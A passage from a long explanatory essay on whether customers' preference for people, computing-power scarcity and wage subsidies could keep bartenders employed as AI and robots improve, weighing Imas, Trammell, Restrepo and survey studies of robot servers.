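Many standard models miss this possibility because in them people divide their budgets the same way however rich they are. Trammell's example is a more precise version of what Imas hopes for, and it requires only a weak preference for people. But it depends on three assumptions that Trammell thinks are wrong: that human service is the only thing that stays scarce, that enjoying it takes no time away from anything else, and that nobody invents a new product.

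### Other things stay scarce too

The supply of natural beaches, historical artefacts, minerals and uncrowded roads will not grow as the number of machines does. Companies can also keep a product scarce by patenting it. If people have more money and ordinary goods cost almost nothing, they may bid up the prices of these scarce things instead of paying more for human service.

Suppose the customers of a beach bar get richer and will pay $6 more for a drink there. If the owner can easily hire another bartender but nobody can make another beach, most of the $6 will probably go to the landlord.

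Trammell notes that mining now makes up 1.2 per cent of American GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, with wages in that sector coming to less than 0.6 per cent. Neither sector is close to dominating the economy, so he sees no reason to assume that human performers will end up with most of the money.

The comparison makes human service look smaller than it is. The arts and entertainment sector excludes bars, restaurants, schools and hospitals, where Imas finds most of the jobs he classes as relational. It does include casinos and amusement parks, where visitors often pay for the machines.

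Competition can keep demand for machines high as well. If every bar on a street doubles its advertising, none gains customers from the others, but any bar that stopped would lose customers. Lawsuits and wars can work the same way. In Trammell's central case, doubling the supply of such a good cuts its price by no more than half, so its share of spending does not fall. This would keep labour from taking nearly all spending, though it would not push labour's share to zero.

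A few very rich people could keep spending on machines instead of human services. Most people eventually have enough cars and clothes, but somebody who wants to live for thousands of years, or to fill the universe with happy artificial minds, can always use more machines. Such a person has a reason to save more than everyone else and may end up with most of the wealth. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel gave both economists the present-day example of Mark Zuckerberg, who he said may hire martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares.

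Imas replied that the rich will consume more once investment pays less, and that earlier tycoons built libraries. Patel thought the tycoons did so partly because they were going to die. Today, when the rich invest rather than consume, their money still supports workers, because people have to build the data centres. Such investment would reduce the labour share to almost nothing only if machines could build more machines without human help.

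### An evening has only so many hours

Trammell's next argument, about customers' time, applies to bars much more directly than the argument that scarce beaches compete with bartenders for customers' money. A customer has to spend part of the evening at the bar to enjoy a bartender's company, and may not go if something better is available, even if the company is free.

Trammell changes the formula to

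*u*(*K*, *L*) = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*

Here *L* is the fraction of their time that people spend on human service, from 0 to 1, and *N* is the quality of what machines provide. People can enjoy machine goods only in the remaining time, 1 − *L*. Collecting the terms that contain *L* gives

*u* = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) + *L*[1 − *N*(1 − e^(−*K*))]

The term in square brackets is what a customer gains by moving time from the machine to the person. Once *N*(1 − e^(−*K*)) exceeds 1, this term is negative and every minute with the person makes the customer worse off, so the best choice is *L* = 0.

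Suppose a customer has a free evening and machine goods are plentiful, with *K* at 5, so that 1 − e^(−*K*) is 0.993. If *N* is 1, an evening at home with the machines is worth 0.993 and an evening with the bartender is worth 1, so the customer goes out. If *N* rises to 1.5, the evening at home is worth 1.49 and the customer stays in. Splitting the evening equally would be worth 1.24, less than staying in.

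More machines of the same quality may not change the customer's choice. The term 1 − e^(−*K*) never reaches 1, so if *N* is 1 or less, the customer goes to the bar however many machines there are at home. Only better machines can then draw the customer away. This is the reverse of the first model, in which people valued human service more highly in comparison as they had more machine goods.

The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that the fourth hour with a bartender is as good as the first. Most people would get tired of it sooner. Suppose instead that spending a fraction *L* of the evening at the bar is worth 2*L* − *L*². A whole evening is still worth 1, but the first minutes are worth twice the average and the last minutes almost nothing. The customer now stays until another minute at the bar is worth less than a minute at home. If a full evening of home entertainment is worth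 1, the customer spends two hours of a four-hour evening at the bar. If it is worth 1.5, the visit lasts one hour, and if it is worth 2 or more, the customer doesn't go.

In this version of the argument, better machines lead customers to make shorter visits before they stop coming altogether. Bartenders could lose jobs even while customers are still coming, because a bar whose customers stay half as long needs twice as many customers to sell the same number of drinks.

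Trammell applies the same reasoning to appetite and tolerance for alcohol. If a customer can drink only two cocktails in a night, each one a bartender mixes replaces one that a machine might have made better. But this mainly threatens bartenders' work mixing drinks. A bartender can serve a machine's cocktail and still provide company, so the customer doesn't have to choose between the two.

The time argument has a similar gap, because Trammell's formula treats human company and machine goods as alternatives, but a bar can offer both at once. He accepts that modern sound equipment has made concerts more fun, though he expects advanced machines to improve robot-made experiences by at least as much. He also doubts that people would value a token human step added to a machine's product, such as one hand-sewn stitch in a sweater, but a conversation with a bartender is surely worth more than that.

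Bartenders also compete with their customers' friends, whom the formula leaves out. Many people go to a bar to see their friends, and friends don't charge for their time. Someone who would never choose a machine over human company might still prefer drinking at home with six friends and a drinks machine to going to a bar. People may always want human company without paying anyone to provide it.

### New products keep arriving

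Trammell's first model also assumes that people choose among a fixed set of goods. He illustrates the problem with this assumption by imagining an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000. The economist sees that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but that a song will always require a singer, so it seems that Mongolians will one day spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, they still spend almost none on them, because people invented cars, smartphones and many other things that no number of horses could replace.

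To include inventions, Trammell lets the most satisfaction that machine goods can provide rise over time:

*u*(*K*, *L*) = *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

*N* is now the limit on how much satisfaction people can get from machine goods, which was always 10 in the first model. Suppose there are 100 units of machine goods and one unit of labour. If *N* is still 10, labour receives 99 per cent of spending. If inventors raise *N* to 100, labour receives 1 per cent. With these quantities fixed, labour's share depends entirely on whether new products keep up with production.

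Patel mentioned a finding by the economist Chad Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. People ran out of valuable uses faster than manufacturers added transistors, as in Trammell's first model. But AI then provided a new use. Patel said that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent in mid-2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had become available.

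Trammell's other example is closer to a bar. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than 50 per cent in 1940 to less than 20 per cent today. Its maker could limit supply to the most profitable amount, which workers as a group can't do. But high profits gave other companies a reason to invent new sodas, which took customers from Coke without tasting exactly like it.

A product's sales can still grow while its market share falls. If Americans buy five times as much soda and Coke's share drops from 50 to 20 per cent, Coke's sales double. The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but according to Trammell, soda consumption per person has grown by a large multiple over the last century.

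Human service may also be harder to replace than a soda. Trammell notes that labour has been the main exception to the rule that people find substitutes for scarce things. Barbers, nurses and teachers have kept their jobs while products have been replaced. He thinks this is because machines lacked the workers' abilities, and he doubts that being human will be enough of an advantage once machines have them. Still, he accepts that it may be, since people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play far better.

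### The rich buy more labour, but the labour share fell

Both sides cite the same historical evidence. In *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, Hubmer (2023) combined household spending records with data on how much of each product's price goes to workers across all stages of production. Richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services, so economic growth should raise labour's share of income if nothing else changes.

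According to Hubmer's 2018 draft, workers receive $6 to $8 more from every $100 spent by a household at the 90th percentile of income than from every $100 spent by one at the 10th. Yet the labour share of the goods in the study fell by 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007.

Hubmer attributes the fall in the labour share to cheaper equipment. The price of equipment relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 per cent a year before 1982 and about 6 per cent a year afterwards. Firms responded by replacing workers with equipment, and the labour share fell most for the goods that used the most equipment. In Hubmer's model, rising incomes offset the effect of cheaper equipment until the early 1980s, when that effect became the larger of the two.

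Trammell thinks the underlying reason is that people kept finding new uses for machines. Each of Hubmer's categories contains many products, and Trammell argues that newer, less labour-intensive ones gradually replaced the old. This interpretation is plausible, but Hubmer's own model has a fixed list of goods and explains the decline mostly through the price of equipment.

Imas interprets the study as support for the more modest claim that spending can shift towards labour-intensive services even while labour's total share declines. Hubmer's results also fit that claim, but they don't show that customers prefer a person to a machine, because the labour in a product includes everyone who helped to make it.

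Imas also told Patel that the labour share may not have fallen if statisticians had kept the same accounting methods. Hubmer's draft describes a consensus that it has fallen, though estimates of how much differ. If Imas is right, automation has not yet lowered the labour share overall, but the gap between rich and poor households' spending would remain.

### Do today's rich show what everyone will buy?

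Imas points out that billionaires, who can afford any machine-made product, still pay for handmade clothes, original art and food prepared by hand. If everyone becomes much richer, Imas expects more people to spend this way.

Trammell objected in a comment under the essay. An American with $40,000 a year might have, say, 40 times the average income in medieval England, but nobody could predict that American's spending from a medieval lord's. The lord kept servants and musicians partly because there were no cars, films or telephones to buy. Trammell argued that today's billionaires may likewise pay for human service only because nobody has yet invented what they would prefer.

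Imas replied that billionaires' choices are informative because they can turn down mass-produced alternatives, which medieval lords did not have. He also thought Trammell was wrong to concentrate on performers, who receive a tiny share of spending. Care, teaching and hospitality receive much more, and he expects the human part of those jobs to become more important as machines take over the rest.

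Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, the share of spending on relational goods may have risen, even though the share spent on performers has not. But this does not settle how much we can learn from billionaires' choices, because a person who turns down every machine available in 2026 might still choose one from 2060.

Trammell has the better argument about billionaires. Their spending shows how rich people choose among existing products, but the dispute is about products that don't exist yet. Imas is more convincing when he says that performers are too small a group to represent all human service.

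By the end of the exchange, Imas accepted that he had overstated the difference between their questions. They agree that new products will appear but disagree about whether these will attract more spending than the relational sector does.

### A smaller share can still mean more jobs

Trammell's conclusion is about labour's share of income, and he takes no position on whether wages will rise or fall in absolute terms. If an economy grows tenfold and its labour share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, workers together still earn two-thirds more.

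For one occupation, the number of jobs is

*B* = *sY* / *w*

where *Y* is national income, *s* is the share of it that goes to bartenders and *w* is a bartender's annual pay. Suppose *Y* grows tenfold and *s* falls to a fifth of its old level. Bartenders together then earn twice as much as before. If each one's pay doubles, the number of jobs stays the same. If pay rises fivefold, 60 per cent of the jobs disappear, although the remaining bartenders are much better off.

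Labour's share of income could stay high even if bartending disappears, because people might spend their money on nurses and tutors instead, or on a few famous entertainers. Trammell mentions that spending on a few stars could keep labour's share substantial without doing most workers much good.

American history since 1980 shows that a falling labour share need not mean less demand for low-skilled work. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* reports that changes in household incomes shifted demand towards both high-skilled and low-skilled occupations. Between 1980 and 2016, this shift accounted for 26 per cent of the growth in high-skilled workers' share of hours and 51 per cent of the growth in low-skilled workers' share. According to Hubmer, the labour share was falling for much of that period. These groups include many different occupations, so the result is not specific to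 bartenders.

Trammell's arguments therefore differ in how serious they are for bartenders. If people in a richer society spend more on beaches and new inventions, they can still spend more on bars than they do now. The argument about time is more serious, because a customer who would rather be at home will not come to the bar at any price. Trammell gives this as one way that wages themselves could fall to zero. He compares it to riding a horse, which most people would not go back to for everyday travel even if it were free.

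### Convenience over company

Some people may already be choosing machines over people. In *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, Borretti (2026) argues that people emphasize trust and relationships when they sell their own work, but want low prices, speed and convenience when they buy from others. His main example is Waymo, the driverless taxi service. He considers it far better than Uber because it has no driver, even though it is slower and more expensive. Trammell also expects nearly everyone to prefer Waymo in the long run.

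If passengers pay more to avoid a driver, the human premium for that ride is negative. But Borretti offers only a personal judgement, with no figures on what passengers choose. Taxis are also a poor guide to bars, because passengers want to reach their destination and conversation with the driver is incidental. Someone who wants only a drink can already buy a bottle and stay at home, so people who come to a bar are more likely to want company. Borretti accepts that the wider question is empirical and can't be answered until AI improves.

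Convenience can hurt a bar even if most of its customers would rather go there than stay home. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Baumol's Sawdust* describes how this could happen. Someone who was undecided about going out stays in, orders food and watches Netflix. The bar is a little emptier, so the next person is less likely to meet anyone there. As customers leave, the owner has to raise prices to cover the same costs, and more people stay home.

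If the bar loses two-thirds of its trade in this way, then under the cost rule the remaining customers must pay three times the premium per drink to keep the bartender, even though they like robots no more than before.

Economists often treat what people choose to pay for, their revealed preference, as the best evidence of what they want. The Institute disputes this, arguing that customers may stay at home because the lively bar they would have preferred no longer exists, and may later persuade themselves that they never wanted it. A reader of Trammell's essay similarly argued that people pay for an experience before they know what it will be like, so advertisers can sell them a poor substitute for real company.

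These objections bear on whether customers end up better off, but they matter less to bartenders, who lose their jobs if customers stay home, whether or not the customers regret it. So far, however, the United States has more bartending jobs than it had in 2011, even though streaming and food delivery have spread since then.

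## The case that some work is not worth a machine's time

Ozimek and Imas expect customers to keep paying for a person, while Trammell expects better machines to draw them away. Bartenders might also keep their jobs, whatever customers prefer, if the machines that could tend bar are worth more doing something else. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out when this could happen and what the remaining jobs would pay.

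He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power. The total amount of any one kind of work is then

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α

where *L* is the hours that people put in, *Q* is the computing power assigned to the work, and α is the computing power that replaces one hour of a person's time. If α is 15, then 30 units of computing power do as much as two people.

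The supply of computing power grows without limit, but it is finite at any moment, so a unit used in a bar cannot be used in a laboratory. The same formula covers physical work, because *Q* can stand for a bundle of computing power and the energy that machines need.

Restrepo makes no exception for work that relies on social contact. He argues that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He doubts that many patients would insist on seeing a person. In the model, customers who prefer people have a higher α, because winning them over takes a better machine, which uses more computing power.

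### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Computing power goes first to what Restrepo calls bottleneck work. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited economic growth requires either the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it to grow without limit too. It is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both stay below some ceiling. Electricity is probably a bottleneck, since factories can't keep doubling their output without more of it. Cocktails are supplementary if nobody would ever pay more than, say, $50 for another one, however rich people became.

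It does not always make sense for machines and people to specialize, as countries do when they trade. *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo's slides for a conference talk on the paper, explains why with an example in which machines make all the bread and people make all the wine. As the number of machines grows, so does the supply of bread, but the supply of wine stays the same. If wine is a bottleneck, its value rises until it makes sense to move some machines into winemaking. If wine is supplementary, its value levels off, and people may go on making it forever.

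Restrepo suggests that hospitality may be supplementary work, along with arts and crafts, literature, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics. His possible bottlenecks include feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. A bar seems to involve both kinds of work, since it provides hospitality and depends on deliveries.

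Restrepo calls these examples "only illustrative" and expects the boundary to depend on what people in the future want and what alternatives they have. His formal result is that machines eventually do all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left to people. He describes this as an intriguing possibility, but *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents it as a prediction.

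### The most a worker can earn

Suppose a unit of computing power produces $2 worth of goods an hour in its best use, and replacing a bartender takes 15 units. Using those units behind the bar means giving up $30 worth of goods an hour elsewhere, so a bar would pay a bartender at most $30 an hour. If replacing a bartender takes 20 units because customers prefer people, the limit rises to $40.

A bartender who keeps the job because machines have better uses must earn less than the limit. Restrepo explains that such work stays with people because there are already too many workers to do it, which keeps their wages too low for them to be worth replacing. In the cost rule, *w* is less than *c*. In his slides, he describes the prospect as "stable employment but no growing wages".

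This limit is also why average wages can rise while the labour share falls towards zero. Imagine an economy of 100 workers who each earned $25 an hour before AGI. After AGI, each unit of computing power adds $2 an hour to the economy's income, and it would take 15 units to replace any worker, so each worker earns $30. Adding more computing power then raises the economy's income without raising wages.

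| Units of computing power | Hourly wage | Workers' total income per hour | Income from computing power per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | $25 | $2,500 | $0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | $30 | $3,000 | $2,000 | 60% |
| 10,000 | $30 | $3,000 | $20,000 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | $30 | $3,000 | $2,000,000 | 0.15% |

Restrepo also proves that the average wage cannot end up lower than it was before AGI. Suppose it fell from $25 an hour to $20. Ten typical workers could then move to a place without AGI and produce $25 an hour each, as they used to. The rest of the economy would lose $200 an hour, but the ten would produce $250. A competitive economy would already have taken advantage of that $50 gain, so the average can't be $20.

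The proof covers only the average, and a particular bartender can still end up poorer.

### If machines become very cheap

More efficient machines do not necessarily hurt bartenders in this model. If progress halves the computing power needed for every kind of work, each unit produces twice as much, or $4 an hour. Replacing a bartender then takes 7.5 units instead of 15, which still costs $30 an hour.

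Bartenders are at risk if their work becomes easier to automate while other work does not. If the requirement falls from 15 units to 1.5 and a unit is still worth $2, a bartender can earn no more than $3 an hour from bartending. Some will move to work that is harder to automate. The rest will be worse off than before AGI, even though the average worker is better off.

A shortage of computing power also protects bartenders most at the beginning, while there are many urgent uses for it. A unit might then produce $10 an hour in science or energy, so using the 15 units needed to replace a bartender would cost $150 an hour. Restrepo shows that if a shortage of computing power limits automation, the value of a unit falls as the supply grows, and then levels off. If it fell to $2 an hour in this example, the most a bartender could earn would fall from $150 to $30 an hour.

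### What the discussants dispute

In *Discussion*, their comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question whether computing power can replace everyone. They give the example of athletes, whose struggles and achievements matter to spectators because the athletes are human. But they add that this may not affect the paper's result for growth, since the economy can keep expanding as long as machines do enough kinds of work.

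If only people can provide some service, and customers will pay more and more for another hour of it as they get richer, the service is a bottleneck that machines cannot relieve, and the pay of the people who provide it can keep growing. If what customers will pay levels off instead, labour's share of income still tends to zero. Imas and Trammell disagree about something close to this, and Restrepo settles the question in advance by assuming that machines can do all social work.

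The discussants also object to the assumption that doubling all the work in the economy exactly doubles its value to consumers. They point out that people change what they buy as they get richer, as Lashkari helped to show in the study Imas relies on. The assumption also leaves out goods people want for status, which are central to Imas's theory.

Restrepo comes closest to a reply in his last slide. He accepts that people value art and sport because humans perform them, but notes that both must compete with AI-made entertainment. He also doubts that something valued for cultural reasons can be a bottleneck, because cultures differ in what they admire. He suggests that the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone came to regard some art form as infinitely valuable, he argues, it would bring rising wages only to a select few.

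That last point fits athletes better than bartenders. Millions of people can watch the same quarterback on television, but a bartender can serve only the people in the room, so meeting a growing demand for bartenders' company would require many bartenders. The harder problem for bartenders is that many other people could do the job.

Thompson and colleagues are also less sure that workers will gain. Restrepo compares a world with AGI to one with no automation. But today's economy is already partly automated, and the last steps could lower wages even if automation as a whole raised them. They add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth.

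The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a similar problem on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell objects that workers who leave for a place without AGI may find that machines have already used up the wood they need. He also worries that investors will stop paying for tools and training that make people more productive. Even so, he sees about a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI, and Fradkin sees about an 80 per cent chance.

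Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if the economy depends on other scarce resources. He argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and rents would still rise. But that sum could rise without helping a bartender who owns no land, since a bar needs premises and higher rents leave less for wages.

### Does a drinks robot need scarce computing power?

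The discussants expect computing power to grow more slowly than in the past. They report that the annual improvement in ordinary microprocessors' performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Slower growth would extend the shortage of computing power that protects supplementary work. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

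But a machine that mixes drinks hardly needs these chips. Robots were making cocktails on cruise ships in 2014, before the current boom in AI. Epoch AI found that even the largest AI models for robots that learn to handle unfamiliar objects typically train on about 1 per cent of the computing power that leading models in other fields use. These robots still lack dexterity, but a shortage of computing power does not seem to be the reason.

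Suppose the $82,000 robot from the earlier example contains $500 worth of chips, and a shortage makes chips ten times as expensive. The robot's price would rise by $4,500, or 36 cents an hour over 12,500 hours. In a bar selling 30 drinks an hour, that adds about 1 cent to the cost of each drink, so the shortage would give the bartender almost no protection.

In Restrepo's slides, physical work requires motors and arms as well as computing power. These parts could be scarce too, but the robot's price already includes what they would be worth elsewhere. If factories want the same arms, the robot's price rises, and so does *c*.

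Scarce chips could do more to protect the rest of the job. Keeping customers company and noticing when one is drunk might require a large AI model that watches and listens all evening. If that model needs a chip that rents for $3 an hour, the robot's hourly cost rises from $11.56 to $14.56, still well below the bartender's $25. The bartender would be cheaper only if the chip cost more than $13.44 an hour. A shortage that severe is possible, but the bar could also keep the robot for mixing and pay a person to keep customers company.

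Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision can already do. By its estimate, people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year. Checking ages by camera is a computer vision task, but a bar that can buy a standard product does not have to pay to develop its own, so its costs may fall sooner.

### Competing for the jobs that are left

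A job that survives automation may not pay well. Workers who lose other jobs may look for bar work, which usually doesn't require a degree. Restrepo's model mostly leaves this out, because it assigns each kind of work to one group of workers. If accountants and bartenders belong to different groups, an accountant in the model who loses a job to AI can't compete for a bartending job.

Imas told Patel that automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators gradually between 1920 and 1940, even though the technology already existed. Researchers found that the operators moved to lower-paid work and that most were underemployed.

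How far pay falls depends on how many more people bars will hire when labour gets cheaper. Suppose bartenders earn $20 an hour and displaced workers increase the number who want the job by 10 per cent. If a 1 per cent fall in pay leads bars to hire 0.5 per cent more people, pay must fall to about $16.50 for all of them to be hired. If it leads bars to hire 2 per cent more, pay falls only to about $19. A minimum wage could prevent some of the fall, but then some applicants would remain out of work. If all of them are hired and customers leave the same total in tips, each bartender also collects 9 per cent less in tips.

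The three positions differ over whether anything would offset this. If Imas is right, bars could absorb new workers without cutting pay. If Trammell is right, demand for bartenders may fall just as more people need the work. On Restrepo's account, the extra workers help keep machines out of bars, but only because they lower bartenders' pay.

Restrepo expects automation to be gradual if it has to wait for more computing power, but sudden if it depends on breakthroughs in AI. If it is sudden, many office workers might apply for bar jobs in the same year.

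### Human service for those who can afford it

Even if customers strongly prefer human workers, few might be employed if only the rich can pay for them. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, predict that income will gather at two extremes, among the owners of AI infrastructure and among a small group of workers whose customers will pay for human presence. Those customers would mostly be people who gained from AI. Workers in the middle, whose skills AI has made less scarce, would be priced out.

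They offer this as a conditional prediction and have no direct evidence for it yet, but a milder version already exists in restaurants. In his essay for EIG, Ozimek observes that more expensive restaurants are less likely to have customers order by tablet or QR code.

An average human premium can hide this problem. Suppose a town has 100 bars of the same size, and a machine would save each of them 45 cents a drink. Customers at 20 expensive bars would pay $3 more for a drink from a person, and customers at the other 80 would pay 30 cents more. The average premium is 84 cents, nearly twice the saving. But only the 20 expensive bars keep their bartenders, so 80 per cent of the jobs disappear even though every customer would pay more for a person.

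If redistribution raised incomes enough to lift the premium in the 80 ordinary bars from 30 cents to 50, all of them would keep their bartenders. Ozimek calls redistribution a political challenge rather than an economic one. One reader of his essay thought that ridiculous, because even the modest redistribution the United States has now meets fierce opposition.

### Who gets the premium

Customers may pay more for a human bartender without the bartender earning more. Suppose customers pay an extra $1 a drink at a bar selling 30 drinks an hour. The bartender brings in an extra $30 an hour and costs $13.44 an hour more than the machine, which leaves $16.56. If plenty of other people would do the job equally well for the same pay, the bartender cannot claim any of it. The owner keeps the money unless rival bars force prices down or the landlord raises the rent.

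A bartender can bargain for a share only if customers want that bartender in particular. If half the regulars would follow a bartender to the bar across the street, the owner has a good reason to offer a raise. Customers who want a human bartender but don't mind which one give no individual bartender this advantage. Tips reach the worker more directly, but an owner who knows the tips are good can offer a lower base wage.

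McGurk and Khachaturov worry about online platforms for the same reason. A platform that certifies workers as human, ranks them and controls their access to buyers can keep much of the premium for itself. They propose letting workers take their verified records with them when they leave, as a bartender might take the regulars. They also note that women, migrants and people on low incomes do much of the care work that depends most on human presence, and may struggle to demand higher pay for it.

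They expect the premium to be strongest in professional care, therapy, education and advice, where the worker is accountable to the client. They think it will be weaker for companionship, since some people already form emotional bonds with chatbots. A bartender's company probably falls in between.

### A wage subsidy

If the jobs that remain pay badly, the government could add to the pay. Ozimek and Ben Glasner, his colleague at the Economic Innovation Group, propose a subsidy that would cover 80 per cent of the gap between a worker's wage and a target. Glasner and Ozimek set the target at 80 per cent of the median hourly wage, which came to $16 in 2024. For an employer-paid wage *w* between $7.25 and $16, the worker would take home

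*w* + 0.8(16 − *w*)

Someone earning $8 an hour would take home $14.40, and someone earning $12 would take home $15.20. For a full-time worker, the subsidy would cost taxpayers $12,800 a year in the first case and $6,400 in the second. The employer would have to pay at least $7.25 an hour, which is more than the largest possible subsidy, so nobody could profit by inventing a job and splitting the subsidy.

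This would cushion workers against crowding. If competition from displaced workers cut a bartender's wage from $16 to $12, the bartender would lose only 80 cents an hour and the government would pay the other $3.20. The government's cost would grow automatically as more people moved into low-paid work. If most income by then went to the owners of computing power, much of the tax would have to come from them.

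Many bartenders would get nothing at today's pay. If tips count as wages, the median bartender earns $16.51 an hour, which is already above the target. If tips don't count, a Texas bartender paid a cash wage of $2.13 an hour falls below the $7.25 minimum.

Owners might try to keep some of the subsidy by cutting wages. Cutting a wage from $10 to $8 would save the owner $2 an hour but reduce the worker's take-home pay by only 40 cents. The Economic Innovation Group argues in *How to end low-wage work forever, Part 2* that workers would notice the cut and competing employers could hire them away. The group accepts that employer-paid wages may fall as the subsidy draws more people into work, but expects total pay to stay higher than before. It also concedes that the government could not run the scheme today, because the government does not collect data on hours and wages for each pay period.

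The same arithmetic reduces what a bartender gains by bargaining. A popular bartender who persuaded the owner to raise a $12 wage by $1 would keep only 20 cents of the raise. But lower wages also make a machine less attractive to the owner, so the subsidy could save some jobs that customers' preferences alone would not.

The subsidy could not save a job that was worth too little to the employer. If a machine could tend bar for $3 an hour and customers didn't care who served them, no owner would pay a person the $7.25 an hour needed to qualify. But if customers at a bar selling 30 drinks an hour would pay 30 cents more for a drink served by a person, the bartender would be worth another $9 an hour to the owner, or $12 in all, and could take home up to $15.20 with the subsidy.

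## How customers respond to robots in studies

The human premiums in the examples so far, from 30 cents a drink to $3, were illustrative. A bar's choice depends on the actual premium and on whether customers would keep paying it as machines improve. Researchers have watched people order from robots, and two at Harvard asked more than 2,000 Americans which jobs AI should take over. Their results show a good deal about how people feel towards machines, but much less about what people would pay to have a person instead.

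### Robots behind the bar

Visitors to Maker Faire, a technology fair in Rome, could order a smoothie or a cocktail from a robot with two industrial arms and a human-looking face. The robot chatted with them and offered them news items. Researchers surveyed 116 people, some of whom had ordered from the robot while others had only watched. On average, they rated their enjoyment 3.9 out of 5 but their intention to use the robot 2.5.

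The low score at the fair doesn't show that people would avoid a robot bartender in a bar, because they met this one in a noisy crowd and there were limits on drinking what it made. The score may still mean that people enjoy meeting a robot bartender once but don't want one regularly.

In another test, 192 people at recreational events scanned a QR code and rated a picture of one of four robot bartenders, assigned at random. Some of the robots were more human-like than others. People with a stronger need for company were more reluctant to deal with a robot. If such people go to bars more often than others, a survey of the general public will understate how much bar customers want a human bartender.

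The more human-like robots also met more resistance, so a manufacturer can't count on winning these customers over by giving the machine a face.

Neither group compared the robot with a human bartender. Somebody who gave the robot 4 out of 5 might have given a good bartender 5 and a rude one 2. Without a score for a human bartender, we can't even tell whether the human premium was positive.

### Imagined and actual ice cream

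Wzietek, Siebert and Roesler (2024), in *Imagination vs. Reality*, asked people to choose between a robot and a person. They studied BonBot, a Swedish café where customers pick an ice cream and toppings in an app and a robot arm behind glass assembles the order.

The researchers first asked 63 people on a university campus, none of whom had heard of BonBot, to imagine visiting such a café. When asked whether they would rather have a human or a robot serve them, 45 chose the human and 18 the robot. The researchers then put the same question to 65 customers outside the real café who had just bought ice cream from the robot. This time 29 chose the human and 36 the robot, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

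Among people who imagined the robot, 71 per cent preferred a person, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used it. Wzietek and colleagues warn that the two groups were not comparable. The people on campus were about 25 on average and the customers about 37, and the customers had chosen to visit a robot café. Experience with the robot may therefore not explain the difference.

That choice could explain the whole difference. Suppose people in the town feel as the people on campus did, with 45 out of every 63 preferring a person, but those who prefer a robot are three times as likely to walk into the café. The café will then have 54 customers who prefer a robot for every 45 who prefer a person, so 45 per cent of its customers will prefer a person, the same share as outside BonBot.

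Wzietek and colleagues suggest asking the same people before and after they meet the robot, which would show whether anyone's opinion changes. An owner faces the same problem when deciding whether to bring back human staff. A survey of customers in a robot café will show little demand for human staff, because many of the people who wanted them have gone elsewhere.

The researchers also asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how much they accepted the robot for this job. Customers gave an average of 94, and 54 of the 65 gave 100. But 29 of the same 65 preferred a human, so at least 18 accepted the robot completely and still wanted a person, which shows that a high acceptance score is compatible with a human premium.

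Both groups also chose among pictures of three robots: a plain industrial arm, a partly human-like machine and one that closely resembled a woman. In each group, 46 people picked the arm. The researchers think this is mainly because serving ice cream involves little social contact, so a machine that looks efficient suits the job. They add that the most human-like robot may have seemed eerie.

The argument that better machines will draw customers away doesn't depend on those machines imitating bartenders. A robot may do better as an obvious machine that is quick and cheap.

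### Where people want a person

The amount of contact in a service seems to affect how readily people accept a robot. In *Rise of the Machines*, Wen, Breazeale and Collier compared attitudes to robots and human employees in hotel check-in, which they class as high-touch, and fast-food ordering, which they class as low-touch. Customers enjoyed dealing with the robot more than with the employee in both settings, but they were more willing to accept and recommend robots for fast food than for hotel check-in.

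Here too, people who enjoyed a robot did not necessarily want to rely on one. A hotel guest might enjoy a robot receptionist but not want to rely on it to sort out a double-booked room.

Bars include both kinds of service. A fan buying a beer at a stadium wants to be served quickly, like someone ordering a burger. A regular at a bar may spend two hours with the bartender, far longer than a hotel guest spends with a receptionist. If the pattern holds, customers should resist robots least at busy counters, but under the cost rule those are also the places where the smallest premium per drink is enough to keep a bartender.

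Deliveries involve even less human contact than fast food. Wzietek and colleagues cite an earlier survey in Tallinn, where Starship Technologies uses delivery robots. In that survey, 55 per cent of people preferred a robot to a human courier, and some said the robot was more convenient.

Another common distinction is between services people buy for a practical purpose and those they buy for pleasure. Customers don't always want a person more when they are out to enjoy themselves, even though saving a minute may matter less to them then. BonBot's customers were about evenly divided, although people buy ice cream for pleasure. The enjoyment comes mostly from eating it, and the person who fills the cup adds only a few moments of contact.

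In their written comments, some of Wzietek and colleagues' participants described services where a person adds more. One wanted human staff in a restaurant so they could talk to the waiter about the wine, and others wanted advice in a shop. So it may be more useful to ask what the employee contributes to the pleasure than whether the service is pleasurable. A bartender who recommends a whisky and talks about it contributes far more than one who silently opens a bottle.

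### After the first visit

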